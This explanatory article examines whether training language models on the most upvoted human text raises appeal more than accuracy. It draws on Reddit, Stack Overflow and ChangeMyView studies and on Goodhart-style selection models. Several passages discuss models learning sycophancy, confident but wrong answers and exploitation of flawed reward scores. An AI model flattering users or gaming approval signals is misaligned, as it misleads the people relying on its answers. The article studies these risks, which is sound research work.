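# Does imitating the humans audiences approve of produce superhuman persuasion or superhuman competence?

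## What does it mean to train only on the most approved human text?

Filtered imitation means training an AI system to copy only human work that passes a test of quality. For a language model, a program that writes by predicting one word or word fragment after another, the developer collects a large body of human writing, keeps only the best and trains the model to produce more like it. Paying experts to find the best among millions of texts would be very expensive, but readers' upvotes, likes and shares are a cheap substitute already available on much of the internet.

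Supporters of this training hope it will produce a model that writes as good human writers do, on any subject and at any hour, without being pushed toward results that no human writer wanted. In their view, the votes simply raise the standard of the people the model copies. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction.

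Critics point out that readers upvote answers that sound confident or flatter them, as well as answers that are right. A model trained on the most upvoted answers would learn both, and the critics expect it to learn to please readers more thoroughly than it learns to be correct. In the bad case, it could persuade almost anyone but would be right no more often than the people it imitated.

### Copying a demonstrator

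Imagine a question-and-answer forum with a million answers, each stored with its question and its vote count. The people who wrote them are the demonstrators: people whose recorded output a model learns to imitate. Someone asks why their bread will not rise, and a baker replies that the water was probably hot enough to kill the yeast. During training the model receives the question and the opening words of the reply, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the word the baker actually wrote becomes a little more probable. It does the same for every word of every answer. If *q* is a question, *a* the recorded answer and $\pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that whole answer, training searches for the parameters that make this sum as large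 as possible:

$$\sum_{(q,a)} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$$

The sum has no term for the bread, so it is the same whether or not the loaf rose, and whether the person who asked was grateful or furious.

Training only on the most approved human text is a form of imitation learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a robotics textbook, defines imitation learning as a class of methods that transfer skills from an expert to a learner. Behavior cloning is its name for the direct version, which maps each situation to the expert's action. The book contrasts imitation learning with reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes a reward function (a formula that scores how well things are going) and the learner finds out by trial and error which actions score well. Imitation learning needs no such formula, because it assumes that the expert's behavior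 is already good. This is a large part of its attraction, since good reward functions are hard to write and a learner that optimizes a bad one can exploit its flaws.

Imitation's weakness is that it assumes a good expert. Gammelli and colleagues warn that if the expert is inconsistent or mediocre, the copy may perform poorly too. A forum is a very inconsistent expert. Some of its million answers come from bakers and some from people guessing or joking, and a model trained on all of them will reproduce that mixture, which is the reason to filter them.

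Imitation is also never exact. Gammelli and colleagues describe a problem called covariate shift, in which small prediction errors add up until the learner reaches situations the demonstrations never covered, where it has little to go on. In text, one odd sentence is enough to leave the model continuing an answer unlike any in its training data. Roboticists address this by letting the robot run, noting where it ended up and asking the expert what to do there. With an archive of old forum posts, there is no expert to ask. So the claim that an imitator stays within the human range is only approximately true, and it is least reliable in situations least like the archive.

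### Keeping, weighting or labeling

The simplest way to favor the best demonstrations is *filtering*, which means keeping them and deleting the rest. On the imaginary forum, the developer trains only on the 1% of answers with the most votes, which leaves 10,000 answers. The sum above stays the same except that it includes fewer answers. The developer uses the votes only to choose answers before training begins. The method is still imitation because no reader votes on the model's own answers.

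The top 1% of answers can be chosen across the whole site or within each question. A single cutoff for the whole site can include a mediocre answer to a question that 200,000 people saw and exclude a superb answer about an obscure yeast strain that eleven people read. Ranking each answer only against others on the same question would be fairer, but few questions attract the hundred answers needed to pick out a top 1%.

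The score can also come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people will rate a text. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses such scores and trains only on samples above a threshold. It also describes an alternative, *weighting*, which keeps every answer but multiplies its term in the sum by $e^{s/\beta}$, where *s* is the answer's score and $\beta$ is a number the developer picks. Suppose the scores are votes, and one answer has 300 while another has none. With $\beta$ at 1,000, the popular answer counts about 1.35 times as much as the other, which is close to ordinary imitation. With $\beta$ at 100, it counts 20 times as much. At 30, the ratio passes 20,000, and the answer without votes has almost no effect on training.

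*Labeling* also keeps all the text. The developer writes each answer's score next to it, so the model learns what both 300-vote and zero-vote answers look like, and then prompts the trained model with a high score. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call this conditional training. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the training text, then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. One of their arguments against plain filtering is that bad text still contains facts and grammar, so removing all of it makes the model less capable. With labeling, the model can learn from bad answers without producing more like them.

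Korbak and colleagues compared all these methods by training small models from scratch, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion word fragments. The goals were to avoid offensive language, avoid leaking personal information and follow Python's official style guide. Ordinary imitation gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and labeling cut that to 0.0011. For all three goals, labeling gave the best or joint-best tradeoff between meeting the goal and general ability. The only method that met a goal better than labeling was filtering, in the Python task.

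Labels did less well in a comparison from robotics. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports scores for simulated walking robots on a scale where 100 is roughly an expert's performance. Filtered imitation averaged 74.0 and a plain labeled method 64.6. An improved labeled method reached 76.5, and most of its lead came from the low-quality collections of recordings, where it beat filtering by 12%. The paper's explanation is that even after a developer throws away 90% of a poor collection, what remains still varies a great deal in quality. The forum's top 1% of answers also vary in quality, though they are better liked than the rest.

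Automatic checkers produced the scores in the language experiment and a simulator produced them in the robotics one, so neither experiment involved readers. They are therefore evidence about how well a model can follow a score, but not about whether a vote count is a score worth following. That question applies equally to all three methods, since each can favor only what the score favors. Only labeling lets a user request a score that no answer on the forum ever earned, such as a million votes, which leaves the model with no demonstration to copy.

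### An early case: GPT-2

Developers have used votes to choose training text for years. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it released in 2019, on a collection called WebText. The collection contained web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, but only if the link had received at least three karma (upvotes minus downvotes). In the notes to *GPT-2*, OpenAI described this rule as a rough indicator of whether other users had found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny".

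A page could enter the collection because it taught something or because it was funny, and the karma count does not distinguish the two. Users also voted on a posted link, under a title the poster may have written, and only indirectly on the page itself. Three karma is also a very low threshold, which screens out pages that nobody cared for but falls far short of selecting the top 1%.

The model trained on this collection did well for its time. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested it on CoQA, a set of questions about documents, and it scored 55 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. That matched or beat three of the four comparison systems, without using any of the test's 127,000 or more training examples. The result is evidence that imitating web text can teach a model tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do, but it doesn't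 show how much the karma rule contributed. Other researchers still adopted the rule. OpenAI never released WebText, but others rebuilt it, and EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2* extended the rebuilt version to Reddit posts from 2005 up to April 2020, again with a minimum score of three.

A later OpenAI project came closer to the imaginary forum. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues took questions that Reddit users had asked in ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") and trained GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to answer them using a web browser. They first trained it to imitate people doing the same task (behavior cloning). For their best model, they added a step that selected among the model's own answers, which goes beyond imitation.

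### Approval, engagement and persuasion

Upvoted text is easy to mistake for text that convinced people, and much of the argument over filtered imitation depends on keeping the two separate. Suppose somebody on the forum asks whether glass is a very slow liquid, as a popular story about old church windows claims. One user explains that it is not, and that the old panes are uneven because of how glassmakers made them. The answer gets 900 upvotes, many of which may come from people who already knew this and enjoyed seeing the story corrected. The upvotes measure *approval*, meaning that onlookers reacted well to the text, but they don't record what the voters believed beforehand.

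Another user insists that the windows prove glass flows. This reply gets a net score of minus 40 and 300 comments, most of them irritated, and visitors stay a long time to read the quarrel. The site's owner would see excellent *engagement*, meaning clicks, comments and time spent. A filter based on engagement would therefore keep the reply, even though a filter based on net votes would drop it.

*Persuasion* is a change in what a person believes or does after reading a text or having a conversation. Here it would mean that someone who believed the church-window story stopped believing it after reading the 900-vote answer. The forum doesn't record such changes. To detect them, a researcher would have to ask people for their opinion before and after they read the answer, and compare them with similar people who read something else. A reply can also persuade people of something false, as the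 minus-40 reply did if it converted a few readers to the liquid theory.

A model trained on the most upvoted answers learns from approval. Whether it also becomes persuasive depends on whether the features that please onlookers also sway people who disagree, which needs to be tested. The features that please and the features that persuade might overlap heavily, or pleasing onlookers might put off the people the writer needs to convince.

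### Competence and "superhuman"

*Competence* means being right or getting the task done, judged by a check that does not depend on the audience's reaction, such as whether the bread rises. *Appeal* is anything else that makes an audience approve of an answer, and a vote count mixes the two in unknown proportions. Some tasks have no independent check. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives the example of judging what a sentence means. If the right answer is whatever people take the sentence to mean, a machine can do better than people only by being more consistent.

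People use "superhuman" to mean at least three things: better than an average person, better than the best person, or as good as the best person every time and for everyone who asks. Cunningham makes the comparison exact by averaging the squared error over questions and setting four standards for a machine. These standards can be far apart, as an invented example shows. A hydrologist and an entomologist each estimate one quantity about rivers and one about beetles. The hydrologist's estimates are 1 too high on rivers and 5 too high on beetles, and the entomologist's are 7 too low on rivers and 1 too high on beetles.

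| Cunningham's bar | What the machine has to match or beat | Squared error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average of the two people's errors | 19 |
| Medium | The error of their averaged answer | 9 |
| Strong | The error of the better person overall | 13 |
| Super-strong | The error of the better person on each question | 1 |

The averaged answer beats both people because their mistakes on rivers partly cancel. With other numbers, the better person would beat the average, so Cunningham does not rank the medium bar against the strong one. When used without qualification, "superhuman" is best read as a strict version of the strong bar, meaning better than the best human demonstrator on a measure that the speaker names.

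A pure imitator that answers river questions like the hydrologist and beetle questions like the entomologist has an error of 1, compared with 13 for the better of the two people. It is superhuman by the strong bar, even though a person had already given every one of its answers. The table also leaves out scale. The best baker on the forum writes her best answer on a good day, for one reader, while a model that always matched it could serve a million readers in a morning.

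The same bars apply to persuasion if we measure the share of readers who changed their minds instead of the error. A model can clear the strong bar on one measure and fail it on the other, and we cannot tell from votes alone which one it has cleared.

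## What sets highly approved text apart?

Researchers have studied how much approval text gains from confidence, flattery and persuasive framing by comparing popular posts with unpopular ones, asking paid raters to judge answers, and checking upvoted answers against a known standard. The evidence is strongest for confidence, though on Reddit confidence matters much less than plain writing.

### Eleven million Reddit posts

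In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) studied 11 million posts from May to September 2020 in 100 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. They defined highly upvoted posts as those scoring in the top quarter for their subreddit that month. They compared these with posts from the bottom half in the same subreddit on the same day, for a sample of about 813,000 posts.

Simply comparing popular and unpopular posts would have been misleading, because a well-known user who posts at a busy hour gets votes for almost any style of writing. So the researchers used a two-week baseline period to record how often each author posted, how often moderators removed their posts and what scores they usually got. They also noted the age of each account. They used only these facts, and nothing about the text, to estimate each post's chance of a high score. They sorted each subreddit's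 posts into ten bands by that chance and discarded any band in which the popular and unpopular posts still had very different authors. The final model compared posts within the same band and adjusted for the day and hour. Any remaining difference between popular and unpopular posts is more likely to come from the text.

The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.40 for readability means that a post one standard deviation more readable than average had 1.40 times the odds of a high score. The last column below shows the probability of a high score that each ratio implies for a post that would otherwise have a 25% chance.

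| One standard deviation more of | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, up or down from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Broad prompts for discussion, as opposed to narrow requests for help | 1.43 | 32.3% |
| Readability | 1.40 | 31.8% |
| Adverbs such as "very" and "really" | 1.05 | 25.9% |
| Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" | 0.97 | 24.4% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24.1% |
| Conjunctions, a sign of tangled sentences | 0.92 | 23.5% |
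| Questions | 0.71 | 19.1% |

Tentative writing gets fewer votes, but the difference is only about half a percentage point. Readers who paid to give a post an award disliked tentative writing about as much, with a ratio of 0.98. These effects are small for any single post, although strict selection can magnify them.

The method can adjust only for what the researchers recorded. Somebody who writes "maybe" three times in a paragraph may know less, and voters may be reacting to that. Goyal and colleagues did not check whether posts were accurate, and they treat a score as a sign of approval, not a guarantee of quality. They also studied posts that open a discussion, so the heavy penalty for questions is little evidence about how to answer one. Several of the subreddits are mostly memes and pictures, where the text is a small part of what people vote on.

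Goyal and colleagues trained a model to predict high scores from the text features. Given one highly upvoted post and one from the comparison group, it ranked the highly upvoted post higher 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler predictor that used only supportiveness, agreement and politeness was right 57.3% of the time. They don't report what share of the variation in scores each feature explains. These results suggest that wording helps predict votes, but a lot of what decides a score lies outside it.

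Separate models for each subreddit did better, averaging 72.6%. The gains were largest where a community's language differed most from the Reddit norm, as on the Dungeons & Dragons and horror-fiction forums. Different audiences apparently reward somewhat different writing, so a model trained on the most upvoted text from the whole site would learn a blend of their tastes.

### Confidence

Confidence seems to matter more to paid raters than to Reddit voters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told the models to sound authoritative in some cases and uncertain in others, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of raters scored each text's quality from 1 to 5, a second marked its errors and a third scored how assertive it sounded.

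Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, so they shared about 46% of their variation (0.68 squared). Complexity of language and quality had a correlation of 0.53, or about 28% shared variation. Raters tended to see complex writing as assertive, so the two percentages overlap and can't be added together.

The 46% is easy to overinterpret. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation may be reversed, with people perceiving answers as assertive because they are good. The instruction to sound uncertain also made models refuse 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and raters in a related experiment by the same researchers penalized refusals more than any other fault.

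The results on errors are harder to explain away, because the researchers removed the refusals first and checked a sample of 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. They found fewer factual errors in the uncertain texts than in the ordinary ones, perhaps because the uncertain texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the paid raters thought the uncertain texts contained more. The raters also missed more of the errors in assertive texts. Tone had changed what they took to be true, which suggests that asking forum users to vote only for accuracy would not remove the advantage of a confident tone.

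However, text can get high ratings without sounding confident. Command 52B, a model in the experiment, earned the same quality scores as others while sounding less assertive. Raters' preference for complex language is also the opposite of what Goyal and colleagues found on Reddit, where being easy to read was one of the biggest advantages a post could have.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. The players saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers with confident openings and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. They relied on answers with plain openings, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, as often as on confident ones, so it seems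 a writer only has to avoid showing doubt to be relied on.

Some of this distrust of hedging is reasonable. Zhou and colleagues also asked nine AI models multiple-choice questions and had them express their certainty. Confidently phrased answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, while guessing would have scored 25%. A reader who preferred the confident answers would therefore have been right more often, but relying on nine in ten of them is still far too trusting. When Zhou and colleagues looked at collections of human judgments used to train AI models, they again found a bias against expressions of uncertainty.

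Hedging on a forum may not be a sign of ignorance. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier research in which language models were less accurate when they sounded certain. One proposed explanation is that models learn from forum answers, in which people who know the subject often hedge. If so, a filter that favors confident answers would throw out some of the better ones.

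### Flattery

Most voters on a forum are not the person who asked the question, so an answer that flatters the asker may have no effect on them. Flattering the crowd may also annoy the asker. Most evidence on flattery comes from a different setting, in which people compare replies that an AI model wrote to one user.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed part of hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that contains pairs of replies and records which one a person found more helpful. The researchers labeled features of each reply and estimated how well each feature predicted the person's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal.

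Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, so agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic. If the baker's questioner had written "I think my water was too hot" and been right, the best reply would have agreed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore graded replies according to whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Across three collections of human choices, including hh-rlhf, the preferred replies were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common. The size of the difference varied, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate.

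That weakens the case that human approval consistently teaches flattery. The paper concludes that pressure to agree exists in some cases, and that its direction and strength depend on the topic, whether the user is right and how the raters were instructed. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found more flattery in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four collections, again by small margins.

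For forum votes, the closest evidence on flattery is a minor result from Goyal and colleagues, in which words of assent, such as "agree" and "OK", had an odds ratio of 1.02. That is a poor measure of flattery, since a post can tell a crowd what it wants to hear without using such words. To measure flattery, researchers would have to know what each community already believed and test whether posts that repeated those beliefs got more votes than equally accurate posts that didn't.

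### Changing minds

The forum r/ChangeMyView lets researchers study persuasion separately from approval. Users post an opinion, explain their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a delta (the symbol Δ) and explains why. Any reader can upvote a reply, but the deltas in this research come only from the original poster.

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) collected more than 18,000 discussions from the forum. It paired each reply that won a delta with the most similarly worded reply in the same discussion that did not win one. This gave 3,456 pairs in which two people had made roughly the same argument to the same person and only one had succeeded.

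The successful replies contained more hedges, but they were also longer, and a longer reply has more room for every kind of word. When Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, the difference in hedging was no longer significant. The apparent contrast with the Reddit result is therefore weak evidence that onlookers and persuadable readers want different things. Cutting discards text, so the test doesn't prove that hedging is useless. The safest conclusion is that hedging did not stop people from changing others' minds, and may have helped.

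Two other differences did remain: successful replies included more links to outside sources and used calmer words. These results therefore agree only partly with those for Reddit votes.

| Feature | High score on Reddit, from Goyal and colleagues | Winning a delta, from Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Slightly lower odds | More hedges in total, but no clear difference at equal length |
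| Heated language | Slightly lower odds for toxic posts | Calmer words, including at equal length |
| Positive words | Slightly higher odds | A smaller share of positive words in opening replies |
| Questions | Much lower odds | If anything, fewer for the length of the reply |

People who want votes and people who want to change minds would both do well to stay calm and make statements. They might need different amounts of cheerfulness and perhaps of hedging. The evidence doesn't suggest that an approved style generally puts off the people a writer needs to convince, but it also doesn't show that approved and persuasive styles are the same. Goyal and colleagues studied opening posts while Tan and colleagues studied replies, so a better test would compare upvotes and deltas on the same replies.

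Style also only partly explained which replies won. Picking the longer opening reply identified the winner about 60% of the time. A model based on the overlap in wording between the reply and the original post was right about 65% of the time, and almost as often when the replies were cut to equal length. Winning replies shared more of the post's small connecting words but fewer of the words that carry its content, which may mean they brought in something new. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were also three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth.

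Tan and colleagues make no claim about causes. A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026), which reuses their data, distinguishes posters who reversed their opinion from those who qualified it or merely conceded a good point. It also notes that the forum's users choose to be there and want a good-faith debate. People who have not asked anyone to change their mind may respond to different writing.

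### Being right

Accuracy also earns approval. In the hh-rlhf analysis, truthful replies did better, and in Hosking and colleagues' experiment with 900 texts, factual errors lowered the quality score, but much less than refusals did. Raters can spot a refusal at a glance, while checking a fact takes effort. Even when Hosking and colleagues asked raters specifically to look for factual errors, the raters agreed with each other less than they did about refusals.

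Computer security is a useful test because experts can check an answer against known standards and most readers cannot. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Fischer, Wang and colleagues examined 1,429 answers containing security code written in Java from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. They judged 785 secure and 644 insecure.

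The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones an average of 5, but a test comparing the rankings of the two groups found no significant difference (p = 0.97). The two results are consistent if most answers in both groups have similar scores and a few very popular insecure answers raise the average. The score therefore doesn't help an ordinary reader judge whether an answer is secure. A developer who keeps only the top 1% of answers could even end up with a larger share of insecure ones, because those few popular answers are the most likely to pass the filter. This last point is inferred from the averages and would need a separate check of the highest-scoring answers.

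Askers, who can mark one answer as accepted, did no better than the voters at picking secure answers. Of the accepted answers, 45% were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample. The reputation of the person answering was almost as uninformative. People who gave secure answers had higher reputations on average, but the effect size was negligible, and 34% of the answers from the site's "trusted users" were insecure.

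Fischer and colleagues suggest that people voted for insecure code mainly because it was simple and solved the immediate problem. The worst category was code for encrypted internet connections, where 70% of the answers were insecure. A typical question came from a programmer whose program would not connect to a server because it could not verify the server's identity. A popular answer supplied a few lines of code that turned the check off. The error message disappeared and the program connected, so the answer passed the only test most readers could run.

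On that reading, the votes did reward competence that voters could see. Voters missed the program's security flaw because nothing on the screen revealed it. This explanation is less cynical than the one about charm and flattery, but it leads to a similar problem for filtered imitation, because a model trained on these answers would learn to make error messages go away.

Age also accounts for some of the pattern. Older answers have had longer to collect votes, and some recommended methods that experts only later found to be broken. An answer from 2009 may have deserved its votes at the time, but it keeps them after its advice is outdated, so a developer who filters training data by score would carry the old advice into a new model.

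Voters may give some weight to warnings. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), an earlier study of the same site, looked at insecure code that had ended up in Android apps. Insecure answers with a security warning had significantly higher scores than those without. Readers may have valued the warnings, or popular answers may attract more people who know enough to add one. Either way, the warnings did not keep dangerous code from being popular, and programmers copied higher-scoring code into their apps more often.

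The insecure code was also more repetitive. When Fischer and colleagues grouped near-identical pieces of code, the insecure groups averaged 3.8 copies and the secure groups 3.0. In the largest insecure group, 32 pieces of code switched off the same kind of identity check. Askers had accepted 13 of the answers containing this code, and only one answer told readers not to use it in a real product.

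## Why might approval-filtered training raise appeal more than accuracy?

Critics of filtered imitation give two reasons to expect it to raise appeal more than accuracy. The first is that votes may depend more on appeal than on accuracy, so selecting answers by votes mostly selects for appeal. The second is that when a model copies an expert, it can pick up the confident tone much faster than the knowledge.

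### Selecting on a mixed score

On the imaginary forum with a million answers, give each answer a competence *C* and an appeal *P*, both in standard deviations above or below the forum's average. Suppose its approval *U* is a weighted sum of the two:

$$U = aC + bP + \text{noise}$$

The weights *a* and *b* describe how strongly voters respond to competence and to appeal. The noise covers everything else, such as the hour of posting. *C* and *P* each follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of *r*. The noise is also normal, is independent of both, and is scaled so that *U* has a standard deviation of 1.

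The developer keeps the top fraction *q* of answers by approval. Animal breeders choose which animals to breed from in a similar way, and their textbooks give the number needed here, the selection intensity *i(q)*. It is the average of a standard normal variable within its top fraction *q*. *Truncation and Threshold Selection* (2013) calculates it by dividing the height of the bell curve at the cutoff by the fraction kept. Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, part of an online text on breeding, lists 1.755 for the top 10% and 2.665 for the top 1%.

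Any trait rises by its correlation with approval multiplied by the selection intensity. Competence has a correlation of *a + br* with approval, where *a* is the direct effect and *br* comes from competent answers being more (or less) appealing than others. The same reasoning applies to appeal, so the averages among the kept answers are:

$$\text{mean } C = (a + br)\,i(q) \qquad \text{mean } P = (b + ar)\,i(q)$$

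Suppose *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.6 and *r* = 0, which are illustrative values, not estimates from a real forum. If the developer keeps the top 1%, average competence rises by 0.3 × 2.665, or 0.80 standard deviations, and average appeal rises by 1.60. An answer with the new average competence would be more competent than about 79% of the forum's original answers, and one with the new average appeal would be more appealing than about 95% of them.

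The filter still made the answers more competent. The next table shows how much that gain depends on the correlation between competence and appeal, using the same weights and 1% cutoff.

| Correlation of competence and appeal | Change in competence | Change in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.60 | +2.00 |
| 0 | +0.80 | +1.60 |
| −0.3 | +0.32 | +1.36 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +1.20 |
| −0.7 | −0.32 | +1.04 |

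Competence falls only if *r* is below −*a/b*, which is −0.5 here. That would require a forum where the pleasing answers are usually the bad ones. If people who know their subject also tend to write well, *r* is positive and the two gains are closer together. The model therefore offers little support for the claim that approval filtering makes answers worse, but it supports the milder claim that appeal gains more than competence, as long as *b* is larger than *a*. Where voters can easily check an answer, *a* may be larger, and then competence gains more. The scores of security answers on Stack Overflow did not help readers tell secure code from insecure code, so *a + br* seems to be close to zero there.

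A stricter filter increases both gains but leaves appeal's gain at twice accuracy's, because *i(q)* multiplies both equally. Keeping the top 10% of answers raises accuracy by 0.53 and appeal by 1.05, while keeping the top 0.01% raises them by 1.19 and 2.38. Keeping 100 answers instead of 100,000 therefore only slightly more than doubles each gain.

Within the kept group, however, votes are less informative about competence. Their correlation with it is 0.30 across the whole example forum but only about 0.10 within the top 1%. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes this as a weak form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. With normally distributed errors, the correlation between a measure and the goal fades slowly as the measure is pushed higher. Competence and appeal also become negatively correlated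 among the kept answers (about −0.2), because an answer low in one had to be high in the other to be kept. A developer who has already cut the forum to 10,000 answers would therefore learn more about their accuracy by paying experts to check them than by comparing their votes.

### Ceilings and lucky answers

A bell curve describes competence poorly on many questions because accuracy has a ceiling. No answer about the boiling point of water at sea level can be more accurate than the correct one. Appeal may have no such limit, since someone can always write a funnier or warmer reply. Once nearly all the kept answers are right, a stricter filter can add only appeal, so the ratio between gains in appeal and gains in accuracy is no longer fixed.

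Luck can be a bigger problem than the ceiling. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) models an observer who wants to imitate the best firms in an industry and has to decide how many rounds of competition to wait for. Half the firms have skill 1 and half have skill 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus its luck, which stays the same for as long as the firm survives. In each round, the worst 10% drop out and new firms replace them.

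When luck followed a normal distribution, the proportion of skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the proportion rose at first and then fell back toward 50%, where it had started. The observer would have done better to imitate firms that had survived 20 rounds than firms that had survived 100.

The same arithmetic applies to a vote cutoff if "skilled" means that an answer is right and "luck" covers everything else that affects its votes, including appeal. The table assumes that half the answers are right and that being right adds one point to an answer's score. It shows the share of kept answers that are right under the two luck distributions from Denrell and colleagues' simulations.

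| Share of answers kept | Right, if luck is normal | Right, if luck is long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 65% |
| 37.5% | 74% | 67% |
| 10% | 87% | 57% |
| 1% | 95% | 51% |

When luck is long-tailed, the best cutoff keeps more than a third of the forum's answers, and keeping only the top 1% is barely better than choosing answers at random. The average score of the kept answers still rises as the filter tightens, so a developer who looked only at votes would think the filter was working.

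When luck is long-tailed, an extra point at the top is almost no evidence that an answer is right, because an answer that scored 30 through luck alone could about as easily have scored 31. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, had argued that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. The later paper adds that repeated selection can make this worse.

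In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more general results for a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the average value of what passes ends up no higher than without a filter as the cutoff rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the value has no ceiling, the average value rises without limit.

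*When is Goodhart Catastrophic*, an earlier essay that grew into that paper, explains the difference by the most likely way to reach a high total of value and error. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of results at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above, so more extreme results quickly become rarer. A very high total therefore most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, a single extreme is more likely than two fairly high numbers, and it usually comes from whichever part has the heavier tail. If correctness has a ceiling, it has no upper tail, so the extremes come from appeal and luck.

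### How lasting is luck on a forum?

In the simulations, long-tailed luck caused the problem only when a firm's luck persisted from one period to the next. When Denrell and colleagues drew each firm's luck afresh in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with long tails, because a firm then had to pass a separate test in each period.

Early luck in forum ratings does seem to last. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on a social news site and found that earlier positive ratings made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct for earlier negative ratings.

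*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) reports a similar experiment in which researchers gave Reddit posts a single random vote. An upvote raised the average final score, and the effect also appeared among the highest-scoring posts. A downvote lowered the average but did not reduce a post's chance of getting a high score. The paper estimates that only 0.25% of daily visitors vote on what they view, which would give the first few voters a lot of influence.

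Luck is far from the only influence on which answers become popular, though. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared the popularity of the same answers in separate trials, after averaging out their position on the page. The correlation was 0.67 when people could see two answers and 0.80 when they could see eight. People therefore have fairly stable preferences among answers, although these may be for appeal as much as for accuracy. A real forum also doesn't average out position, because each answer goes through only one sequence of positions.

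These experiments show that luck has a lasting effect, but not that its distribution has a tail long enough to make strict filtering fail. A 25% boost is modest, and the very uneven spread of votes on Reddit doesn't settle the question, because the result also depends on how being right affects votes. Suppose being right doubles an answer's votes, however many people see it. Ranking answers by the logarithm of their votes gives the same order as ranking them by votes, and on the logarithmic scale being right adds a fixed amount. If luck follows a log-normal distribution, a common lopsided shape, it becomes a bell curve on that scale and strict filtering works. If being right instead adds ten votes, however many people see the answer, the same luck makes strict filtering fail.

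Doubling seems more plausible for mistakes that readers can see than for hidden ones like the insecure code. A larger audience contains more people who will reward a correct answer if they can spot the mistakes, but it brings more votes of every kind if they can't. A developer could reduce the risk by showing each answer to several new groups of readers, in random order and without its score, and keeping the answers that did well with every group. This would remove much of the effect of luck, but an answer that charmed the first group would probably charm the others too.

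### When errors depend on the answer

Most of these results assume that whatever inflates a score is unrelated to whether the answer is right. But readers may judge some kinds of answer more accurately than others, and that alone can stop a filter from raising accuracy.

*When is Goodhart Catastrophic* includes an example in which readers judge every answer perfectly except middling ones, those within one standard deviation of average. Their errors on middling answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Readers overrate some of these answers so much that middling answers fill nearly all of the top-rated 1%. However strict the filter, the average competence of the kept answers cannot rise by more than about one standard deviation. It would keep rising if readers made errors of the same size on every answer, so more accurate readers can produce a worse selection.

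*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers a harsher case, where the worst answers' scores can exceed their quality the most. The lowest-quality answers then get the highest scores, even when the errors have light tails, and quality falls faster when the tails are lighter. Something similar could happen on a forum because a writer who ignores the facts has more freedom to please. For example, it is easier to promise that one line of code will fix everything if the writer doesn't care what the line does. The popular answers that turned off a server's identity check fit this description, although they are one category of answer on one site.

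A commenter on the essay makes the related objection that a good judge of written proposals might still be fooled by a proposal containing superhuman manipulation, and doubts that such errors would behave like independent noise. This objection applies less to filtering human-written text, because forum voters face only human persuasion.

If the developer replaces votes with a reward model, the tails of its scores can be measured. Kwa and colleagues had a chatbot write 16,000 short texts and scored them with a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were roughly normally distributed, as were a smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random word fragments. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues take these results as a sign, though not proof, that the errors have light tails too, but they think the errors are probably not independent of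 true value. This is some evidence against the worst effects of luck in reward models, but errors tied to the kind of answer could still cause trouble.

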